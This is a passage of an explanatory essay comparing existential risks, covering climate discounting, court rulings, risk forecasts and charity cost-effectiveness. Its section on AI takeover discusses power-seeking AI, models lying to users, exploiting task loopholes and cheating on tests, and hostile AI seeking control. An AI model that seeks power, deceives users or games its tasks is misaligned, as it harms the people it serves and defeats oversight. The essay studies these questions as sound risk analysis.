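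Nordhaus defended his rate on other grounds. He argued that it should match the returns people actually get, because money not spent on cutting emissions can be invested. At 5.5% a year, $22 million grows to $1 trillion in 200 years, which the people of that time could use to repair the damage. The arithmetic is correct, but the money helps them only if somebody sets it aside, every generation in between leaves it alone, and the damage is of a kind that money can repair, which the loss of an island under water is not. Stern's supporters add that market returns show how people trade off their own present and future, which is no guide to what one generation may do to another.

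Schmidt and Barrett mention two arguments for a small positive rate of pure time preference. One is that each generation may favour people closer to it, as parents favour their children. The other, from the economist Martin Weitzman, is based on uncertainty about which rate is right. If we think 1% and 4% are equally likely to be correct, the average of the two present values, $137 billion and $0.4 billion, is about $69 billion, the same as a single rate of 1.35% would give. The lower rate dominates because the present value at the higher rate adds almost nothing to the average. The further ahead we look, the closer the effective rate comes to the lowest one we take seriously.

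### Stern's allowance for extinction

Stern's 0.1% stood for the chance that humanity would no longer exist, rather than a preference for earlier people. A benefit in 2200 is worth nothing if nobody is alive to receive it, so it makes sense to multiply its value by the probability that somebody will be.

An extinction risk of 0.1% a year implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. Stern's review conceded that this seemed high, since humanity could hardly have lasted so long if the risk had always been that great. The figure was a modelling assumption, not a forecast. The model takes the risk as given, like the growth rate, and the risk lowers the value of cutting emissions. This is odd, because anyone who believed the figure would surely want to ask whether the risk could be reduced. Halving it would cut the chance of extinction this century to about 5% and double humanity's expected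 future from 1,000 years to 2,000.

Stern reached his demanding conclusions about climate policy mainly by refusing to discount the welfare of the next few dozen generations, without counting quadrillions of people. Those generations span about a thousand years, which is a short future by longtermist standards.

### What courts and governments have recognised

#### Germany: the freedom of people already alive

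In 2019 the German parliament passed a law to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from their 1990 level by 2030. It set yearly limits up to 2030 but none for later years. Several groups challenged the law, including German children and people living in Bangladesh and Nepal. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) rejected most of their arguments. It did not find that Germany was failing in its duty to protect life and health, and left parliament wide discretion over how to meet that duty.

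The judges did accept an argument about freedom. The constitution obliges the state to stop climate change at some point, and parliament had chosen to limit warming to well below 2°C and preferably 1.5°C. Any such limit implies a finite budget of carbon dioxide. Nearly everything people do uses some of it, and nobody can yet remove the gas from the air on a large scale. The more the law allowed people to emit before 2030, the harsher the later restrictions on travel, heating and work would have to be. The judges held that one generation may not use up much of the budget while making little effort to cut emissions if this leaves the next with a drastic burden. They also held that parliament must leave the natural world in a state that later people can look after without "radical abstinence".

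The freedom in question belonged to the complainants, who expected to be alive after 2030. The judges stated that unborn people and future generations have no fundamental rights that anyone could assert in court. The state has a duty to protect them, but the duty is "objective", meaning that it binds the state without giving anyone a claim. The judges also turned away two environmental associations that tried to sue as "advocates of nature". The court avoided the non-identity problem by resting its decision on living people, since a girl who was twelve in 2021 would be the same person under either version of the law.

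The court ordered parliament only to set out, by the end of 2022, how the targets would continue from 2031. It did not require parliament to raise its 2030 target or commit firmly to 1.5°C. Within months, parliament nonetheless raised the 2030 target to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

#### The United Nations: a declaration and an advisory opinion

The General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. Governments pledged to consider later generations' interests when they make policy and to do more long-term planning. The declaration is not a treaty, so no state has to change a law because of it, and nobody can sue a state for ignoring it. Its most definite result is a General Assembly review of progress in the session that begins in September 2028.

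The International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between states, went further in an advisory opinion in July 2025. The General Assembly had asked it what states must do to protect the climate for present and future generations, and what follows if they fail. According to the text that the United Nations published, the judges agreed unanimously on these duties, among others:

- Every state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent activities under its control from causing significant harm to the climate, and must cooperate with other states in good faith. These duties belong to customary law, so a state cannot escape them by leaving a climate treaty.
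- Each member of the Paris Agreement must prepare a series of increasingly ambitious national plans. Together, the plans must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Each member must also take measures that are capable of achieving its own plan.
- A state that breaches these duties must stop. It must also compensate the states it has injured if they can show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and their losses.

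The duty to prevent harm holds states to a high standard of effort, but a state that has done everything it reasonably could does not breach it merely because global warming exceeds 1.5°C.

The judges did less for future generations than the question put to them would have allowed. They described present generations as trustees who must preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on, but they treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting other rules and held that it creates no separate obligation under the climate treaties. States must give due regard to later people's interests when deciding how to carry out their existing duties. An individual's right to bring a claim against a state depends on the particular treaty, and the opinion did not create a way for anyone to sue on behalf of people born in 2200.

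An advisory opinion, unlike a judgment, does not bind states, but the treaties and customary rules it interprets do. In May 2026 the General Assembly backed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions (allAfrica, 2026). The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the eight against. According to the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis*, the resolution requires the UN Secretary-General to report on states' compliance for the September 2027 session.

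#### National courts after the opinion

Judges in the Netherlands have cited the opinion in a case about Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. Greenpeace sued the Dutch state, and in January 2026 the judges found that the state was breaching the European Convention on Human Rights by protecting the islanders too little and by treating them differently from people in the European Netherlands without good reason. According to the Hague District Court's *Dutch State insufficiently protects Bonaire inhabitants against climate change*, the state has eighteen months to write binding interim targets for the whole economy into law, and it must draw up and carry out a plan by 2030 to help Bonaire adapt. The judges did not say how large the emissions cuts should be, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights* (2026).

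It is hard to tell how much difference the opinion made. Opinio Juris' *From Vulnerability to Rights* (2026) points out that the judges started from a 2024 judgment that a group of older Swiss women had won at the European Court of Human Rights. As in Germany, the rights at stake were those of living people.

A Paris court also cited the opinion when it ordered the oil company TotalEnergies to include emissions from the use of its products in the plan it must publish about the risks it creates. Both the Dutch and French rulings are under appeal, according to Taipei Times' *Climate hopes shift from politics to the courts* (2026). Governments may also be able to block a lawsuit by changing the law, as New Zealand's did with a case against six companies.

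### Which of these duties would apply to AI

Around 130 million children are born each year, so most of the people alive in 2100 have not been born yet, and harm to them is reason enough to cut emissions. The duties that people accept in climate policy therefore do not depend on enormous numbers of future people. Schmidt and Barrett argue similarly about institutions that it takes fewer disputed assumptions to show that we can improve life over the next few thousand years, if humanity survives, than to show that we should plan for millions of years.

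These duties also do not require us to ensure that later people exist. An empty world would satisfy them, just as it satisfies the simple duty not to harm future people. Only two of the ideas suggest a reason to avoid an empty world. The first is an impersonal principle that counts extra good lives, which would treat the empty world as a loss, though Parfit's principle for groups of equal size would not. The second is the image of present generations as trustees, which resembles stewardship in this respect, but the International Court of Justice used it only to interpret rules about harm. The case for keeping humanity going has to rest on other reasons, such as Scheffler's or Frick's.

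If AI left later people alive but badly off, the moral duties would carry over almost unchanged. Suppose a government used AI to make its power permanent. People born under it would have a complaint about their rights, even if they owed their existence to the regime. The German court's reasoning about freedom fits this case well, because it concerns a step taken now that cannot be undone and that leaves later people, some of them children today, with fewer choices. The court heard the case in 2021 partly because a complaint made after 2030 might have come too late, which shows that waiting for the harm is not always reasonable.

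The law would be harder to apply to AI. The German constitution's clause on future generations protects the natural foundations of life, and the customary duty to prevent harm that the International Court of Justice applied concerns the environment, so judges would need some other basis for a case about AI. They would also have no measure of how much AI development is too much, comparable to the carbon budget that let the German court connect what people emit now to what others must give up later.

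Both courts accepted a form of precaution that could apply beyond climate change. The German judges held that, where the science is uncertain, parliament must take account of sufficiently reliable signs that serious or irreversible harm is possible. The International Court of Justice relied on the principle that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against such harm. But it regarded the risk from greenhouse gases as "indisputably established", and the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is not established in this way. Before applying either form of precaution to AI, a court or parliament would have to decide whether the signs of danger were reliable enough and what the precautions would cost.

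Extinction caused by AI would violate the rights of everyone it killed, which is a powerful reason to prevent it. The duties familiar from climate policy provide no additional reason based on the generations that would never exist.

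## Comparing the threats: the odds given to AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

A parliament needs some idea of how likely the danger from AI is to judge whether precautions are worthwhile. If it must also prepare for pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, it has to compare the dangers. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* the probability that each of them would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

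| Threat | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All threats together | 1 in 6 |

The total also covers threats not in the table, including a 1 in 30 chance of a disaster from some unforeseen human activity.

These odds are Ord's own judgements, and he warned readers not to treat them as objective or precise. He thought each could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if he had overestimated the risk from AI and underestimated the risk from climate change by that much, AI would still be about eleven times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a review posted on an online forum, doubts that anyone can know such odds to within a factor of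 three. It also points out that the scope of the AI estimate is unclear. Ord mainly discusses a system that seizes control, but he also mentions the deliberate misuse of AI and a gradual handover of power to machines. An estimate that includes all three should be higher than one for takeover alone.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. The other 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, at first with their own group and later with the other. Since nobody would survive to be paid for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers paid for persuasive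 arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

In the tournament, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a human population below 5,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 9%. The table shows each group's median estimates for extinction by 2100.

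| Cause of extinction | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |

The table has no row for climate change because the organisers asked about temperatures and clean technology, not about extinction from warming. Both groups ranked AI first, as Ord did. But superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, whereas Ord rated engineered pandemics 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. His figures also include futures in which people survive with no prospect of recovery, so they should be somewhat higher than forecasts of extinction.

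*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months, although the organisers had hoped that argument would bring them together. Astral Codex Ten's essay on the results, *The Extinction Tournament*, notes that the groups gave similar answers wherever there was a clear record, such as how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, but disagreed about things that had never happened. Disagreement about whether AGI was coming explains only part of the gap, because superforecasters raised their median probability of human extinction from AI only to 1% when told to assume that AGI would exist by 2070.

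The two groups also differed in ways that had little to do with evidence. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took the AI risk seriously, complained that he had to spread his effort over dozens of questions and met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

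By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on all the short-term questions and their views of the long-term risks, so the experts' smaller errors on AI do not show that they are also right about extinction.

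### What experts say now

In 2023, the best-known survey of AI researchers asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high figures (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). According to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), between 38% and 51% of researchers in the survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

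Results depend heavily on who answers. Asked nearly the same question, the audience at a 2026 Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of about 50%. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the researchers' question to 241 AI models. The models' answer adds little, because they learned from what people have written on the subject.

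The answer format also affects the estimates. In the 2022 tournament's public survey, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The effect is probably weaker among experts, but nobody knows by how much.

The newest large set of forecasts comes from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it considered two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period:

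| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two thirds of that risk, or 10%, to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. These are forecasts of mass death rather than extinction, so the 10% is not comparable to Ord's 1 in 10.

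Recent evidence favours the rapid scenario over the slow one. In a survey that opened in April 2026, the panel's median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, an Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel has become more impressed with AI since 2025. Superforecasters' most common view of AI's importance by 2040 moved from "technology of the decade", like credit cards, to "technology of the century", like electricity.

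Some prominent researchers are now far more worried than the panel. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher publicly warned of human extinction, and others in the field backed the warning. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several of their estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave more than 10% within a decade. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. These people know the systems well, but they are also the ones whose figures reach the news, so their estimates don't show what a typical researcher thinks.

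In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen because the worst emissions path now looked unlikely and scientists had narrowed the range of possible warming. He said the risk from nuclear war had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026. For pandemics and AI, he saw large changes that raised the risk and others that lowered it. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones so heavily that none of these changes was large enough to alter them.

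### Counts, models and arguments

The figures "1 in 1,000,000" and "1 in 10" rest on different kinds of evidence. For asteroids, astronomers can count craters and the objects that cross the Earth's orbit. They have found nearly all of these objects more than a kilometre wide, and none is known to be on course to hit us this century. The chance of a large impact is well established, though how many people would survive one is less certain.

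Humanity's long survival is evidence that the risk of extinction from natural causes is low. Our species has existed for at least 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about one in 500 million. If it had been 1 in 10,000 per century, the chance would have been 82%. This argument doesn't work for human-made threats, because nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century and AGI doesn't exist yet.

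Estimates of the risk from climate change rest largely on physics. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds change as well, so the actual warming would be higher and is harder to estimate. When Ord wrote his book, the UN climate panel gave a two-thirds chance that it was between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, which left roughly a one in six chance that it was higher. The likely range is now 2.5–4°C, and the panel is 95% confident that the figure is below 5°C. There is no comparable model of how 5°C of warming would affect governments, trade or the chance of war.

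For AI, the estimate rests mainly on argument. One common argument, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out in 2021, has six steps. The percentages are the probabilities he gave at the time, each on the assumption that the earlier steps are true:

1. By 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI systems that plan and act on their own (65%).
2. They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
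3. Systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people in high-impact ways (65%).
5. This will grow until humanity has lost power completely (40%).
6. Losing power in this way will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's estimates gives about 5%, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The product is sensitive to small changes. If the first five figures were each ten points higher, it would be 12%, and if they were each ten points lower, it would be under 2%. We cannot determine by experiment whether the fifth figure should be 30% or 50%.

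Estimates of existential risk differ widely. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't rely on such numbers, and notes that they don't worry much about an alien invasion either. But showing that a high estimate is unreliable doesn't show that the danger is small, and a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess about the odds. The objection is a better argument against using an AI estimate to two significant figures than against taking the threat seriously.

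Ranking the threats also tends to put an overestimated one first. Suppose there are ten, each with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and that each estimate could be anything from a hundred times too low to a hundred times too high, with errors spread evenly across the orders of magnitude between. The highest of the ten estimates then has a 94% chance of being more than ten times too high. This is a reason to reduce the estimate for whichever threat ranks first when the evidence about it is weak, and the evidence about AI is much weaker than the evidence about asteroids. The size of the reduction depends on how large the errors are, which is also a matter of judgement.

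### The "Climate Endgame" dispute

Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in their 2022 paper *Climate Endgame* that scientists had dangerously neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, and they called for research on whether warming could cause worldwide collapse or even extinction. They were more concerned about famine, disease, extreme weather and conflict striking together than about heat, which they didn't expect to kill everyone on its own. A failed harvest in one region, for example, might lead to an export ban, then unrest and then a war. They estimated that on a high-emissions path, about two billion people could be living by 2070 in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. Such places are now rare and mostly in the Sahara.

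Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers had already studied extreme scenarios too much. Thousands of papers had used emissions paths that assume implausible growth in coal burning, and in their view stressing catastrophe could distort policy and frighten people needlessly. Kemp's group answered that the climate might respond more strongly to emissions than expected, and that societies could break down at lower levels of warming.

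The critics have the better case on emissions. Ord, who takes worst cases very seriously, also concluded in 2024 that the world was heading for somewhere between the two lowest of the four standard emissions paths, not the highest. Neither side has much evidence on how fragile societies are, because no modern economy has gone through 3°C of warming. Kemp and colleagues were calling for research, not predicting extinction, and even a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would justify funding that research.

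### Would AI systems try to take over?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) disputes the third and fourth steps of Carlsmith's argument. Both depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that this is enough to show that AI is likely to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that one must also show that many AI systems would want power so much, and care about us so little, that they would accept a permanent catastrophe to get it.

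Flawed training produces flawed goals, but Thorstad thinks the known flaws are too small to support fears of catastrophe. Researchers rewarded one simple system for opening chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would also be misaligned, but nobody would fear it. In a well-known example, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also argues that mathematical theorems about power-seeking don't establish the strong claim.

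The opposing case starts from how companies build AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that an automated process adjusts billions of numbers in a model until it behaves well in training, without engineers writing in its goals. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to know what the model would do in a new situation. Developers have tried hard to stop models from lying to users and exploiting loopholes in their tasks, but have not fully succeeded. Scher and colleagues infer that developers are not on track to solve the harder problem of controlling systems more capable than people, where a single failure could be final.

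GPT-4o's answer shows that it could identify what people consider right, which is weaker evidence about how a model would act when its task rewarded something else. Ord made the same distinction in 2024 when he said the difficulty was no longer giving AI enough information about ethics but "making them care". Thorstad also sets a stricter condition than the danger requires, because even if most systems were harmless, one sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could be enough.

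Thorstad is right, however, that a model that cheats on a programming test is very different from one that would destroy humanity, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully defend their view of how hard alignment is. His argument counts strongly against anyone who thinks takeover is nearly certain, but less against someone who puts it at 5%, because a person can consider the case for takeover unproven and still give it a 5% chance.

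### How soon, how final, how neglected, and what makes what worse

A full-scale nuclear war could begin at any time, and its probability changes from year to year with politics. Climate change is already doing damage, but the worst of it would come over decades and centuries. Forecasts for AI differ. The panel's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming that it arrives this century, while the 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 2033 for a somewhat different definition. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that superhuman AI will kill everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision, and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. A nearer threat leaves less time to learn before acting, but delay on climate change is still unsafe because carbon dioxide stays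 in the air for so long.

The clearest difference between AI and the other threats is humanity's chance of recovering from a catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity and a 3% chance of extinction by AI, so they seem to have thought that about one such catastrophe in four would cause extinction. For nuclear war their figures were 8% and 0.55%, or about one in fifteen. Superforecasters gave lower figures, but with a similar contrast between the two threats. Nuclear winter would probably spare some regions and a virus might never reach a remote island, but a hostile AI might seek out the survivors. AI could also cause an existential catastrophe without killing most people, by taking permanent control. Warming is gradual enough for people to move and adapt, although they can't bring back extinct species or restore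 Greenland's ice within any useful time.

Climate change is by far the least neglected of the four threats. The world spends well over a trillion dollars a year on cutting emissions and adapting, much of it on energy projects that also earn a return. Ord estimated in 2020 that all work aimed specifically at existential risks received less than 0.001% of the world's annual output, or under a billion dollars. Nuclear security has since lost a major donor, the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the field's funding. Many people in biosecurity expected Covid to bring a burst of excessive caution and then neglect, but according to Ord the burst never came. He found spending on defence against future pandemics disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. Spending on AI safety has grown quickly but remains tiny compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable.

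The threats also affect one another. AI can help scientists design vaccines, but it can also help someone with little training make a pathogen. AI might undermine nuclear deterrence if one side believed it could use the technology to find and destroy the other's missiles. Tension between great powers makes nuclear war more likely and gives each side a reason to rush its AI programme and neglect safety. Climate change could add to that tension by causing food shortages and migration, so it may contribute more to existential risk than the 1 in 1,000 that Ord assigned to it directly. AI could make clean energy cheaper, though its data centres use a lot of electricity.

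These connections make any table of separate threats somewhat artificial. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, Ord could have counted the resulting disaster under AI or engineered pandemics. Some members of the 2026 panel found it hard to imagine a catastrophe in which AI played no part, which is one reason they attributed so much of the total risk to it.

### When climate change ranks above AI

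The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in October 2026 that climate change had until recently been his "anxiety of choice". In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried to be. One way to approach his question is to ask what we most want to prevent.

If threats are ranked by their harm to people who will exist, climate change has a strong claim to come first. The harm is almost certain, will continue for centuries, and will fall heavily on people who did little to cause it. Someone who thinks the duty not to inflict a known harm is stricter than the duty to guard against a speculative one will rank climate change above AI, and so will anyone who finds the arguments about AI takeover unconvincing.

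The ranking is less clear by expected deaths, even if we ignore everyone born in later centuries. In 2021 the economist Daniel Bressler estimated that climate change would cause 83 million extra temperature-related deaths by 2100, on a path to about 4°C of warming. A 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive would have about the same expected toll. The superforecasters' 0.38% implies about 30 million deaths, fewer than Bressler's estimate for climate change, while the experts' 3% implies 240 million, far more than his estimate. The comparison is rough, since Bressler left out deaths from floods, famine and war but assumed more warming than now seems likely.

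If the aim is to avoid a permanent end to humanity's prospects, AI ranks above climate change on nearly every estimate that covers both. Ord's odds for AI are a hundred times his odds for climate change, so AI would still rank higher if his AI figure were fifty times too high. The ranking would reverse only if AI takeover were extremely unlikely, or if warming were much more likely to cause a permanent collapse than most researchers think. Either way, where the next dollar should go also depends on how far spending can lower each risk.

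## A charity budget: bed nets now or AI safety for the future

A charity choosing between threats needs to know how much its money would reduce each one. Suppose a foundation has $1 million to give and no commitment to any cause. It could buy insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect people from the mosquitoes that carry malaria, or fund research on making advanced AI safe. The nets would save about 250 lives, mostly of young children. The research would have only a tiny chance of preventing an existential catastrophe caused by AI.

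Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, compare the effects of spending $100 on bed nets and on AI safety. For bed nets, they use the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate of about $4,000 per life saved, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. No similar evidence exists for AI safety, so they assume a 0.1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the next hundred years. They also assume that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would lower that chance by 1%, from 0.1% to 0.099%. They regard both assumptions as cautious. Together, these assumptions imply that $1 billion would lower the risk by one in 100,000, and $100 would lower it by one in a trillion.

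To turn that into lives, they multiply it by the expected number of future people, for which they give three estimates. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes ten billion people a century for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts. The middle one, 10¹⁸, allows for a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the solar system. Their main estimate, 10²⁴, gives more weight to space settlement and to conscious computer programs, which they count as people. The table shows the lives saved, or the equivalent, for every $100.

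| Spending | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Asteroid survey up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bed nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Even on the lowest estimate, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as the nets.

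### Asteroids, where the evidence is firmer

Asteroids make a useful check on the AI figure, since the risk from them is much better understood. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which looks for large asteroids near the Earth, began in 1996 and had cost $71 million by 2012. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an asteroid ten kilometres wide would have a 1% chance of ending humanity if it hit us, and that with enough warning we could deflect it or store food, reducing that chance by a twentieth. On these assumptions and the lowest population estimate, the survey saved 0.05 lives per $100, only twice as many as bed nets.

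NASA has already carried out this survey, so the foundation can't fund it. Finding the last few asteroids of this size would cost up to $1.2 billion, and the chance of one hitting us in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million. The search would lower the risk of extinction by roughly one in 300 billion. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, bed nets would save about 800 times as many expected lives per dollar.

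Estimates of how much a dollar reduces extinction risk vary widely, even for asteroids. The $20 billion deflection system that Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley discuss would reduce that risk about 9,000 times as much per dollar as this search. This is mainly because they assume a one-in-a-million chance of an extinction-level impact, while the calculation for this search implies about one in 15 billion. If two calculations about the best-understood threat can differ this much, the figure for AI could easily be wrong by as much.

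### What has changed since 2021

The cost of saving a life with bed nets has hardly changed. In May 2026 GiveWell approved a $276 million grant for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, half of those nets would not otherwise reach anyone, and the grant should prevent roughly 67,000 deaths. That is about $4,100 per death prevented, or 0.024 lives saved per $100. The full cost is somewhat higher, because the grant pays for only part of the distribution.

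Much more has changed on the AI side. A 0.1% risk now looks low, since even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 0.38% for extinction by AI this century, and the experts gave 3%. If we use 3% and keep everything else the same, $100 saves 0.24 lives among the eight billion people alive today, about ten times as many as the nets. The foundation would then not need to consider later generations to favor AI safety. But this assumes that $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, which nobody has tested.

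AI safety is also less neglected than it was. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation with AI risk among its main causes, spent under $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill say that neglect is crucial to their argument, and they aren't sure it would still work if a tenth of the world's output already went to protecting the long-term future. Spending is far below that. If the good done by an extra dollar falls in proportion to total spending, spending would have to reach about $120 billion a year before an extra dollar did as much good when spent on bed nets, even on the lowest population estimate.

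In 2025 the paper became a chapter of an Oxford collection, *Essays on Longtermism*. Another chapter, Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguishes two conclusions that readers might draw from it. The first is that a little more money should go to a few neglected risks, and the second is that concern for the far future should reshape a large part of what society does. The standard arguments establish only the first, but a foundation deciding how to spend $1 million doesn't need the second.

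### Thorstad's model

The estimate of 10¹⁴ future people allows humanity ten thousand more centuries. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that people who think existential risk is high are not entitled to assume anything like that. His model starts with two simplifications: every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. We survive this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

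v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At Ord's total risk of one in six, that is five centuries. At a risk of 0.1%, it is 999 centuries.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later centuries. Our chance of getting through this century goes up by f × r. If we do get through, we have this century plus the expected future beyond it, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The gain is

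f × r × v/r = f × v

The benefit of cutting this century's risk by a given percentage does not depend on r. When r is higher, there is more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects balance exactly. With r at one in six, a 10% cut lowers this century's risk from 16.7% to 15% and lengthens humanity's expected future from 5 centuries to 5.1.

A 10% cut in the risk would still be a great achievement, worth a tenth of a century's lives, or about a billion. But under this model, AI safety loses most of its advantage over bed nets in the table. If the risk stays at one in six per century, we should expect about 50 billion future people, 2,000 times fewer than the lowest estimate. Spending $100 on AI safety would then save 0.06 lives instead of 100. That is still more than twice as many as the same money would save through bed nets, but a modest error in any of the assumptions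 could reverse the result.

A pessimist could reply that the risk from AI is higher. Ord put it at 1 in 10, a hundred times the 0.1% behind that result. If $1 billion still prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, $100 saves about six lives, and AI safety is again a far better use of the money than bed nets. Thorstad allows that work on existential risk may be very valuable, but disputes that its value is astronomical. Without astronomical stakes, though, donors need real evidence about what the money achieves, whereas a rough guess was good enough when the margin was 4,000 to one on the most cautious estimate.

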